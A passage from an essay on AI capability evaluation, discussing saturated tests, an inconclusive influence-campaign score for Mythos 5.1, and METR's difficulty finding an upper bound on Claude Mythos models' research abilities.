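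A saturated test can also produce an alarming score that is hard to interpret. On a test of running political influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its higher risk tier. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they would have applied equally to a reassuring score. Evaluators should decide before running a test which scores they would accept as evidence of high or low risk.

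### Outside testing without an upper bound

Harder tasks are not always available when evaluators need them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on what the model could do. It could not find one, and said that doing so through capability testing alone would require more hard tasks. It still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

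For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on a questionnaire, the interview and the developer's scores on 212 benchmarks, and added three tests of its own. The model did very well at training a small language model quickly, where it could measure its progress at every step. It was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that real AI research depends more on these last two skills than most evaluations do, because feedback is often scarce and expensive.

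Selecting tasks by difficulty can't fix poor content validity. Benchmark builders prefer tasks that a program can score, and models improve fastest on tasks with clear feedback. In a benchmark of research ability, making those tasks harder would measure the same part of research better, but judgement about which problem to work on would be as poorly covered as before.

In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. The evidence for the improvement came mainly from the same model-training task and from Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.
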